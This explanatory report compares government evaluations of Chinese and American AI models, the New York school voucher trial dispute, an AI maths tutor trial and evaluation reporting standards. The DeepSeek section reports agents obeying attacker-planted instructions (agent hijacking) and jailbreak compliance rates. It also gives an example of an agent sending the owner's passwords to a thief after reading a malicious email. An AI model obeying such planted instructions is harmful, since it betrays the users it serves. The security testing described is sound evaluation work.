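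### CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gave these main results:

- The best American model solved "over 20% more" software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.
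- One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker (agent hijacking).
- With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past refusals, that model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

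Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk, however, CAISI's researchers described the results as preliminary and wrote that including a model did not mean recommending or endorsing it.

Whether DeepSeek trailed "far behind" depends on the task and the American model. In December 2025, CAISI published these scores, in per cent, alongside an evaluation of another Chinese model:

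| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
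| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 lost to GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks but beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Lutnick's description fits the cyber results, where the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1, but not the MMLU-Pro results, where the difference was about one point.

The cost claim is based on a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. The release gave only ratios for hijacking and party narratives, so readers couldn't tell how common either problem was.

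### Objections to the evaluation

Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models and has a stake in open ones, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. His objection to the political wording is fair when applied to the press release, in which Lutnick called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed that phrase to the report itself and applied it to Chinese models in general, although CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's.

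Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, whose results might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models and not specific to DeepSeek. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but the release gave no separate security results for it, and one model isn't enough to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open.

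Hartford mainly accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and the downloaded model, which doesn't have to send data anywhere. He was right that CAISI had reported no backdoors or spying. But CAISI ran the downloaded models on its own machines, so its security findings also apply to them. An agent running on someone's own computer can still read a malicious email and send the owner's passwords to a thief. Hartford's suggested test, watching a local model's network traffic to see that it sends nothing, wouldn't detect this weakness.

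How CAISI handles safeguards matters more for comparing Chinese and American models. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later Chinese model, CAISI left the American companies' extra filters on for the security tests but added none to the Chinese models, as if someone were hosting them without further protection. For the capability tests, it turned the American filters off. Each setting suits its test, because customers encounter the filters, while an assessment of maximum ability should avoid them. But the security gap then partly reflects the filters, and the capability gap includes abilities that ordinary American customers can't use.

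Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, made the narrower objection that a weak harness had lowered CAISI's SWE-bench score for DeepSeek. That score was much lower than the company's own, while CAISI's scores on two knowledge benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam were close to the company's. CAISI has since acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. It used the same kind of harness for the American models, so the low score doesn't by itself show that CAISI overstated the gap.

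### How scores become months

A difference of 12 percentage points means little to most people, so evaluators often convert it into time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula:

lag = D − T,

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score.

The formula uses one score per model. CAISI calculates this score with a simpler version of the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), making the curve equally steep for every task. CAISI then fits straight trend lines to the scores of the leading American and Chinese models and compares the lines, which smooths out the jumps between releases.

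Epoch AI's scores for a few models show how much the answer depends on the comparison:

| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

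Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model in this group to reach Kimi's score, so Kimi's lag is 5.0 months. The lag is 4.3 months when measured only against OpenAI's models and 2.4 months when measured only against Anthropic's.

Changing the benchmarks can have a larger effect. If another set had put Kimi two points lower, at 149.6, GPT-5 would already have reached its score and the lag would be 8.4 months; with Kimi two points higher, the lag would be 4.3 months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but the scores still aren't precise enough to justify giving the lag to the nearest month.

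### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks. V4 scored much lower than Opus 4.6 on three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table: a set of cyber challenges (32% against 46%), ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language (44% against 60%). On the other six, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, so on those alone V4 would appear to match a model released less than three months earlier.

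Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that the three benchmarks had a huge influence on the result. CAISI's weighting helps explain why. CAISI gave five fields equal weight, then divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. With the nine benchmarks V4 took, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, or half in all.

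Brand and Lambert also had doubts about each test. CAISI had run V4 on only part of the cyber set and estimated the rest, it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and PortBench is private. Hartford had also objected to private tests in 2025, because outsiders can't reproduce them. But a developer can't train a model on tasks it has never seen, so a private test is a useful check on suspiciously good public scores. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its suite in advance and hadn't picked benchmarks for their results. A dated public record of the suite and the weights would let others verify this.

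Most scores on the six benchmarks that favour V4 are above 90%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The three difficult benchmarks are therefore more informative about the leading models, although relying on so few tests to decide the result is risky.

Some of the disagreement is about how to test models in general. Brand and Lambert would test each model with the harness and prompts that suit it best, as its users do. Better harnesses could raise American scores too, so this objection doesn't show whether the lag would grow or shrink. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

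CAISI's report on V4 was more favourable to DeepSeek on cost. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only comparison because CAISI had excluded American models that were much weaker or cost much more per token. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which it found was similarly capable on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28. CAISI's comparison is the one needed for choosing the cheapest adequate model, while UK AISI's shows how much cheaper a given level of cyber ability had become.

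### Several lags for one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators tested it. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test: 70 short tasks, and simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Yaroslavvb used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Counting from the release dates gives these lags:

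| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Cyber ability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The two governments agree about cyber ability on most tasks. The longer British figure measures how well a model keeps up a long attack, and UK AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has few networks for testing this. The first and fourth rows conflict, since both are meant to describe general ability. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding higher still, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

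CAISI's estimate of the best Chinese model's lag fell from about eight months in May to about six in July, but the two models it assessed performed similarly. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both, and seven points higher on the eighth, a set of cyber challenges. CAISI's July table also omits ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest results, and adds a new cyber benchmark. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap may therefore come from the change in tests.

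UK AISI's headline range of "4 to 7 months" covers GLM-5.2 and V4, but it fits V4 less well. In the simulated attack, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even at its release. V4 therefore lagged by at least seven months on that test. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) omits the word "cyber", though the article includes it. UK AISI had warned against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

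Epoch AI's estimate of four months, published on 29 May 2026, is the average lag since January for the leading open models from any country. It mostly reflects Chinese models, because the highest-scoring open models in Epoch's data came from China. It therefore measures a similar gap to CAISI's May estimate of eight months, and the two estimates differ largely because Epoch and CAISI disagree about which benchmarks best represent general ability. Brand and Lambert cite a range of three to seven months on Epoch's index since early 2025, just below CAISI's figure.

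Epoch also expressed the gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The lag is shorter because it measures only the time since closed models passed the open models' present level, and most of the progress after GPT-5 came from November onwards. The lag is also not a forecast of how long open models will need to reach today's best. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

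The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) did not estimate how many months Moonshot's next model trailed American ones. The model's overall cyber score was based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the institutes wrote only that it was "significantly below" the leaders. In the simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters more than the average to the owner of a poorly defended network.

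## Randomised trials in education and their disputed effects

CAISI's critics objected to its choice of benchmarks and the weight it gave them. A randomised trial that uses one established test leaves fewer of these choices, but education researchers have still argued over such trials for years. The best-documented case is a school voucher experiment that began in New York City in 1997. Two teams analysed the same pupils' scores and disagreed about whether vouchers had helped Black children.

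### The lottery

A school voucher pays part or all of a child's fees at a private school. *The Effects of School Vouchers on College Enrollment* (Chingos and Peterson, 2012) describes how New York's voucher programme began. The mayor wanted to raise money to send struggling public-school pupils to Catholic schools, but opponents said this breached the constitutional separation of church and state. Private donors then set up a foundation that offered low-income families up to $1,400 a year for three years, enough to cover most of the average Catholic-school fee of $1,728.

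More than 20,000 pupils showed interest in about 1,300 vouchers, so the foundation awarded the vouchers by lottery. The research firm Mathematica ran the lottery in May 1997 and evaluated the programme with a Harvard group led by the political scientist Paul Peterson. They followed 2,666 pupils who had been in kindergarten to fourth grade at the time, some of whom had been offered a voucher and some of whom had not.

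Each spring for three years, the pupils took a standard test of reading and maths. The researchers averaged each pupil's national percentile ranks in the two subjects. A rank of 20, roughly where these pupils started, means a pupil scored higher than 20% of American pupils in the same grade. The older pupils had also taken the test before the lottery, except for about 11% who were ill, refused, or had their papers lost. The kindergartners hadn't taken it, because children who can't read are hard to test.

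Winning the lottery didn't oblige a family to use the voucher. About 74% of the families used it in the first year, and 53% of the pupils were still at a private school in the third. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of offering a voucher or the effect of attending a private school. The two are related by

effect of attending = effect of the offer / difference in attendance between the groups.

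If an offer raises scores by 5 points and attendance by 60 percentage points, and affects scores only through attendance, then attending raises scores by 5/0.6, or about 8.3 points. Peterson's group counted pupils as attending only if they attended for all three years, so if one or two years at a private school also raised scores, its estimate was too high.

### A gain for Black pupils

*Test-Score Effects of School Vouchers in Dayton, Ohio, New York City* (Howell, Wolf and colleagues, August 2000) presented results from New York and from similar experiments in Dayton and Washington, D.C. Black pupils who used vouchers gained about six percentile points over two years on average across the three cities, and about four in New York. Other pupils did not gain significantly in any of the cities. The Harvard Crimson's *Professor Defends Voucher Study Against Attack* incorrectly reported the gains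 as percentages.

The media-criticism group FAIR collected headlines about the voucher study. The Los Angeles Times headline, "Voucher Study Finds Gain for Black Students", was accurate. The USA Today headline, "Test Scores Rise for Pupils with Vouchers", generalised the result for Black students to all pupils with vouchers.

Mathematica objected three weeks later. In a press release quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), it called claims of success in New York "premature" and said that the second-year results showed no overall difference in scores. Education Week (2000) reported that Mathematica was also concerned that, among Black pupils, only the sixth graders had made statistically significant gains. The summary of the two partners' joint report, *School Choice in New York City After Two Years* (Myers, Peterson and colleagues, 2000), also mentions a strong gain only in sixth grade.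 Peterson told the Crimson that Mathematica did not dispute his finding, because it agreed that the New York effect for Black pupils was statistically significant.

An effect can be significant across all grades combined without being significant in any single grade. Suppose vouchers raise scores by 4 points in each of four grades, and the standard error in each grade is 3.6 points. None of the four results is significant, because 4/3.6 is 1.1 and significance requires 1.96. The standard error for all four grades together is half as large, so the combined result is significant, because 4/1.8 is 2.2.

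Mathematica could not show that vouchers had worked only for the oldest pupils without evidence that the effect differed between grades. *Efficiency, Bias, and Classification Schemes* (Peterson and Howell, 2003) points out that Mathematica found no significant difference between grades in the second or third year. Peterson and Howell's own third-year estimates of the gain from attending a private school were 7.4, 3.4, 7.5 and 10.9 points for Black pupils who had started in first, second, third and fourth grade. These estimates did not differ significantly from one another. Mathematica's reminder that there was no overall effect was fairer, since most headlines had left it out.

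The final report on New York, published in 2002, gave a larger figure. After three years, the offer of a voucher had raised Black pupils' scores by 5.5 points. In 2003, using sampling weights that Mathematica had since revised, Peterson and Howell put the gain from attending a private school at 8.4 points. In *What the Harvard/Mathematica Study Says*, a summary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kafer and Johnson (2002) wrote that the vouchers had "impressive effects, especially for African-American low-income students". The word "especially" suggests that other pupils gained too, but the estimated effect of the offer for all pupils together was 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.3 to +3.1. By then, the effect for Black pupils in Washington had become slightly negative, though not significantly so.

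### Putting the untested pupils back

The Princeton economists Alan Krueger and Pei Zhu then reanalysed the New York data, which Mathematica had made available in full. Krueger and Zhu (2002), in *Another Look at the New York City School Voucher Experiment*, first reproduced the gain of 5.5 points exactly. They then changed the analysis in steps. The table shows the estimated effect of a voucher offer on Black pupils' scores in the third year, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors:

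| Analysis | Pupils | Gain in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 519 | 5.5 | 2.3 to 8.7 |
| Using the groups in which the lottery took place | 519 | 5.2 | 2.0 to 8.4 |
| Without adjusting for first-test scores | 519 | 5.1 | 1.4 to 8.9 |
| Adding older pupils with no first test | 577 | 4.6 | 1.0 to 8.1 |
| Adding kindergartners | 733 | 2.8 | −0.5 to 6.1 |
| Adjusting for grade, and for first-test scores where they exist | 733 | 2.8 | −0.2 to 5.8 |
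| Also adjusting for family background and other traits | 733 | 2.2 | −0.8 to 5.1 |
| Adding pupils whose father is Black but whose mother is not | 807 | 1.5 | −1.3 to 4.4 |

The original analysis left out every pupil without a starting score, because it adjusted each later score for the starting one. Krueger and Zhu argued that a randomised trial doesn't need this adjustment, because the lottery makes the two groups alike on average even if nobody measures their starting scores. Adjusting mainly makes the estimate more precise. The third row of the table supports this, since dropping the adjustment barely changed the estimate but widened the interval. Leaving out these pupils therefore discarded good data. Including them increased the whole sample, of all ethnic groups, by 44%.

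The kindergartners made the largest difference. Among the 156 Black pupils in this group, those offered a voucher scored about 6 points lower in the third year than those not offered one, though the interval runs from about −14 to +1.5. The estimates for the other grades were all positive, with the largest, 10.5 points, for the oldest pupils. But the oldest Black pupils offered a voucher had, by chance, started about 6 points ahead of their control group, which probably accounts for some of that gain.

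It is unclear whether the youngest pupils responded differently. When Krueger and Zhu tested for any difference in effect among the five grades, they got a P value of 0.21. When they tested only for a steady increase with age, they got 0.05. They chose the second test after noticing the pattern, which makes its result less convincing.

### Who counts as Black

In the parents' survey, respondents could choose only one ethnic group for the mother, from a list that included "Black/African American (non-Hispanic)", "Puerto Rican" and "Dominican". Mathematica then assigned that group to the child. A child with a Black mother and a Dominican father therefore counted as Black, but a child with a Dominican mother and a Black father did not. The Daily Princetonian's *Krueger and Zhu challenge Mathematica's voucher study* (2003) reports Krueger as saying that Mathematica had acknowledged this as an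 oversight and said it had not designed the experiment to compare ethnic groups.

Krueger and Zhu counted a pupil as Black if either parent was. They noted that in the 1990 census, 85% of children in the New York area with a Black father and a Hispanic mother were recorded as Black. This definition added about 10% more pupils and lowered the estimate from 2.2 to 1.5 points, a much smaller drop than adding the kindergartners caused and well within the margin of error.

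Krueger and Zhu also examined why vouchers might help Black pupils but not others. Howell and Peterson had suggested that housing discrimination confined Black families to areas with worse public schools, so their children had more to gain by leaving. If so, other pupils at the same schools should have gained too. Krueger and Zhu compared pupils from the same public schools and found that a voucher offer raised Black pupils' maths scores by 5.5 points and lowered the other pupils' scores by 3.3. Peterson and Howell replied that a school can treat Black pupils worse than their classmates, which is possible but differs from their original explanation.

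A claim about one subgroup also needs evidence that the effect differs between subgroups. By a rough calculation from Krueger and Zhu's figures, treating the groups as independent, the effects for Black and Latino pupils differ by 6.3 points in the original sample (interval 1.8 to 10.8) and by 4.2 points (−0.4 to 8.9) when the untested pupils are included. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is therefore fairly good in the original sample and weaker in the larger one.

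### "No more than a trivial effect"

Krueger and Zhu concluded that vouchers probably had "no more than a trivial effect" on Black pupils' average scores. Gewertz (2003) reported this in Education Week under the headline "Study: No Academic Gains From Vouchers for Black Students". But the interval in the last row of the table extends to 4.4 points, which is most of the gain the original researchers had reported. The reanalysis showed that the evidence for a gain was fragile, but it could not show that there was no gain. Krueger and Zhu were more careful in their final sentence, where they said only that the vouchers probably did not lower Black pupils' scores.

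Peterson and Howell defended the decision to leave out the untested pupils. They argued that random assignment produces comparable groups only if it is carried out correctly, and that without a first test nobody can check that the groups began with similar scores. The lottery had been complicated, and the first-year report had contained wrong sampling weights, which made the control group appear to have started significantly ahead. Researchers also had to match the untested pupils to later tests through their parents' survey forms, although children and parents sometimes used different surnames. Peterson and Howell suggested that some parents might have brought a different child to the later sessions, for which families received $50 to $100, but they gave no evidence that anyone had.

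Krueger and Zhu's own tables give some support to these doubts. Boys made up 41% of the Black kindergartners who were offered a voucher and 60% of those who were not, a difference that chance would rarely produce in a single comparison. But the tables include many comparisons, and most show no such gap.

Two planning documents also suggest that the original researchers had not left pupils out because of the results. Their proposal from December 1996, before the lottery, excluded children who did not complete the application process, which included a test. In the other document, written before the first follow-up tests, they named the initial scores as the benchmark for later ones. Neither passage explains why they went on testing the kindergartners for three years. Peterson and Howell say that leaving some children out of the sessions might have made families suspicious.

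### 108 out of 120

Peterson and Howell's main evidence was a table of 120 estimates for Black pupils, of which 108 were positive and significant. They used different combinations of sample, definition of "Black" and background variables, and repeated each analysis for all three years. This was more open than reporting a single preferred analysis, but the 108 results aren't independent, because most of the estimates come from the same few hundred children. Also, 84 of the 120 estimates leave out the kindergartners, whose exclusion was the main point in dispute.

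The count also depends on the significance threshold, which Peterson and Howell set at 0.10 and Krueger and Zhu generally set at 0.05. The two teams got nearly the same result when they ran nearly the same analysis, which included the kindergartners and adjusted for grade and, where possible, first-test scores. Krueger and Zhu got a P value of about 0.07 and described it as just short of significance, while Peterson and Howell got about 0.05 and marked it as significant. The teams' estimates looked further apart because one reported the effect of an offer (2.8 points) and the other reported the effect of attending (4.8 points).

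A city deciding whether to offer vouchers needs to know the average effect of an offer on the children who get one, including those who never use it, while a parent deciding whether to accept a place needs to know the effect of attending.

Peterson and Howell also accused Krueger and Zhu of searching for an analysis that gave the result they wanted. The economists had used 12 additional background variables in a version presented in August 2002 and 28 in one presented in April 2003. With kindergartners included, adding all of them reduced the estimated effect of attending from 5.3 to 3.6 points. The criticism is fair, because nobody had registered the list of variables in advance. But it also applies to the original study, since no registered plan had named Black pupils as the group to examine or the mother's ethnicity as the way to identify them. Peterson and Howell also said that the economists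 applied the either-parent rule only to Black pupils, but one table in the 2002 version of the reanalysis also applied it to Latino pupils.

Myers and Mayer of Mathematica took a position between the two teams. Peterson and Howell quote them as replying to the reanalysis that a voucher offer had "a small positive impact" on Black pupils under every definition, and that the impact was concentrated among the oldest pupils.

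The lottery determined only who got an offer. Some pupils did not come back for later tests, and METR had the same difficulty when programmers in its second trial withheld tasks. Researchers also had to decide whose scores to count, how to define a subgroup, and which of the two effects to report. Both teams agreed that the overall result, which required the fewest of these decisions, was close to zero.

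### What happened when the pupils reached college age

Chingos and Peterson later avoided most of the missing data by matching 99% of the original pupils, including the kindergartners, to national records of college enrolment, which didn't require anyone to attend another test session.

Across all pupils, Chingos and Peterson found no significant effect on college enrolment within three years of expected high-school graduation. Among Black pupils, the offer of a voucher raised enrolment by 7.1 percentage points and using one raised it by 8.7, relative increases of 20% and 24%. The summary highlighted the 24%. For Hispanic pupils, the offer produced a nonsignificant gain of 1.7 points. Chingos and Peterson wrote that they could not say with confidence that the effects for the two groups differed, so the results don't establish that vouchers helped Black pupils more than Hispanic pupils.

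A longer follow-up changed which subgroups stood out. Chingos and Peterson (2015), in *Experimentally estimated impacts of school vouchers on college enrollment and degree attainment*, again found no significant overall effect on enrolment or four-year degrees. In the abstract, they report large, significant gains for the children of mothers born in the United States, and only marginally significant gains for minority pupils. The estimates for children of foreign-born mothers and for non-minority pupils were negative but not significant. These subgroups overlap with the earlier ones, so the results may partly reflect the same pattern. But the problem of multiple comparisons also applies to subgroups, and some may appear to benefit by chance.

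They also found "substantial bias due to attrition" (pupils dropping out) in the original test-score evaluation. Krueger and Zhu had looked for this problem in 2002 and decided that it was probably minor. The bias casts doubt on both teams' estimates, which depended on the pupils who returned. Peterson deserves credit for publishing a result that undermined his own earlier work.

Other researchers had come to treat the overall result as the main one. In *Distributional Effects of a School Voucher Program*, Bitler, Domina and colleagues (2013) summarised earlier research as showing no average effect on achievement. They examined whether gains for some pupils had offset losses for others, this time by comparing pupils at different achievement levels.

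### Measuring effects in standard deviations

Percentile points are of little use for comparing trials that used other kinds of test, so education researchers usually report a standardised effect size:

effect size = (average score with the programme − average score without it) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. An effect of 0.5 moves the same pupil to about the 69th.

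An effect size in standard deviations depends on whose scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. Krueger and Zhu used the national figure for percentile ranks, 28.9 points. By that measure, the original gain of 5.5 points is 0.19 standard deviations, and their own final estimate of 1.5 points is 0.05. But the experiment's pupils had less varied scores than pupils nationally. In the control group, the standard deviation for Black pupils' first maths test was about 18 points. The original gain in maths of 7.0 points is 0.24 standard deviations by the national measure and 0.39 by the pupils' own. Using the participants' own standard deviation can therefore make a study look more successful if their scores are similar to one another.

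Small effects also require very large trials to detect. A trial that uses simple random assignment to put individual pupils into two equal groups needs about 390 pupils per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 6,300 per group for an effect of 0.05. Trials that assign whole schools need even more pupils, because those at the same school tend to get similar results.

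In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019), Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined large trials commissioned by a British foundation and a US federal agency. They found that the average effect was small and that the confidence intervals were often too wide to show whether a programme had worked.

### Who ran the study, and who wrote the test

How researchers conduct a study also affects the size of the effect they report. In *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (2016), Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of school programmes. Effects were about twice as large in small studies as in large ones, in published studies as in unpublished ones, and on tests written by the researchers as on independent tests. Selective publication can explain some of this. A small study needs a large measured effect to reach significance,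 so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overstate the effect. Programmes may also work better in small studies, because their designers can supervise a few classrooms more closely than several hundred.

Tests written by the researchers create another problem. If a programme teaches 50 unusual words and the test covers those words, the pupils in the programme will do much better, but this is weak evidence that they read better in general.

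In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Rebecca Wolf and colleagues (2020) found substantially larger effects when a programme's developer had carried out or paid for the research. They also found evidence that this gap isn't explained entirely by developers with better programmes being more willing to pay for evaluations. Their comparison can't show which choices led to a larger effect in any particular study. A developer can influence the choice of schools, the test, the amount of support teachers get, and whether a disappointing study is published, without anyone altering a score.

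### Rules for missing pupils and suitable tests

Wolf and colleagues took their data from the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to review studies of school programmes. Its reviewers judge each study against published standards, and two of the rules address problems that arose in the voucher dispute.

Under one rule, reviewers judge attrition by the overall dropout rate and the difference in dropout rates between the groups. The higher the overall rate, the smaller the difference must be, so a trial can lose a fair number of pupils if both groups lose similar shares. In the third year of the voucher experiment, 68.8% of the older pupils offered a voucher took the test, compared with 64.6% of the control group.

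If attrition is too high, the researchers have to show that the remaining pupils in the two groups started at similar levels. A starting difference of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable. One between 0.05 and 0.25 is acceptable only if the analysis adjusts for it, and a larger one disqualifies the result. Peterson and Howell report average starting scores of 20.4 in the voucher group and 21.1 in the control group for the Black pupils who returned in the third year. The difference is roughly 0.04 standard deviations, small enough to need no adjustment. The kindergartners had no starting scores, so they can't be checked in the same way.

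The rule reduces the risk of bias but can't eliminate it. Pupils with the same starting scores may differ in motivation or family support. Chingos and Peterson found attrition bias in the voucher experiment even though the starting scores were well balanced.

Another rule requires an outcome test to measure what it claims to measure, give reasonably consistent results, and be administered in the same way to both groups. The test also can't be so closely tied to the programme's materials that only one group has had a chance to learn the answers, which excludes tests like the one on 50 unusual words.

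These checks take place after a study is finished. Since 2018, education researchers have also been able to record their plans beforehand in the Registry of Efficacy and Effectiveness Studies, which resembles medicine's trial registries. An entry gives the research questions, design, outcomes and planned analysis. An entry for the voucher experiment could have stated whether the analysis would include kindergartners, how the researchers would define ethnicity and which subgroups they planned to test. Krueger and Zhu could still have disagreed with those decisions, but the two teams would have had less reason to suspect each other of picking an analysis for its result.

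### An AI tutor with two opposite results

A trial can also lead to contradictory headlines without any dispute over missing data or subgroups. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with maths at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some pupils used an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4. Others used a version that was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer and was given information from teachers about the problems and common mistakes. The rest had only their notes and textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam on the same material without AI.

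Both AI groups did much better than the control group during practice, and the group with the hint-giving tutor did best. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary AI assistant did worse than those who had practised without it. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group.

A company selling AI to schools could truthfully cite the practice scores to report that AI greatly improved pupils' work, and a critic could truthfully cite the exam scores to report that it harmed their learning. The practice scores measure what pupils can do with the AI, while the exam scores measure what they can do alone, so the exam matters more to a school that wants pupils to learn maths. The tutor produced the best practice scores, but on the exam it only avoided the harm and gave no clear benefit.

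The words "without guardrails" in the title matter because the harm appeared only with the ordinary assistant. The headline "AI harms learning" would extend that result to the tutor, and "AI tutors raise maths scores" would leave out the exam.

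## Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Bastani and colleagues published both the practice scores and the exam scores from the Turkish trial, so readers can see why its two headlines conflict. Reports on AI models often leave out such details. Researchers and government institutes have therefore proposed standards for what evaluation reports should contain, and lawmakers now require some disclosures.

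### What a reader needs to check a result

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 75% on a benchmark, five points ahead of a rival's 70%. Its full report shows that the company left out the 20 of the benchmark's 400 tasks that its own model refused. The 75% is therefore 285 of 380, while the rival's 70% is 280 of 400. If refusals count as failures, the company's model scored 71.3% and its lead is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +8.

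A reader could do this calculation with only the number of tasks in the benchmark, the number counted and the number solved. Other checks need other details:

| Detail in the report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version | whether customers can get the model that earned the score |
| Harness and settings | whether the models had the same tools, memory and number of attempts |
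| Task set, exclusions and failed runs | how the score changes under another counting rule |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | whether chance could explain a difference |
| Comparison group | whether people or rival models took the same test |
| All outcomes and variants tested | whether the headline figure is the best of many |
| Funding and ties to the developer | who had an interest in the result |
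| Redactions | whether the conclusion depends on hidden evidence |

### STREAM for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how the model performed, what they compared its performance with, and how they interpreted the results.

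A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and, on most criteria, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For the task set, the minimum is the number of questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the total number of questions and an explanation of how the developer chose that part. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that falls short of full credit on any applicable criterion.

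The information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper reports expert scores but the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. This saves readers from searching several documents, but a low score doesn't always mean the information is unavailable.

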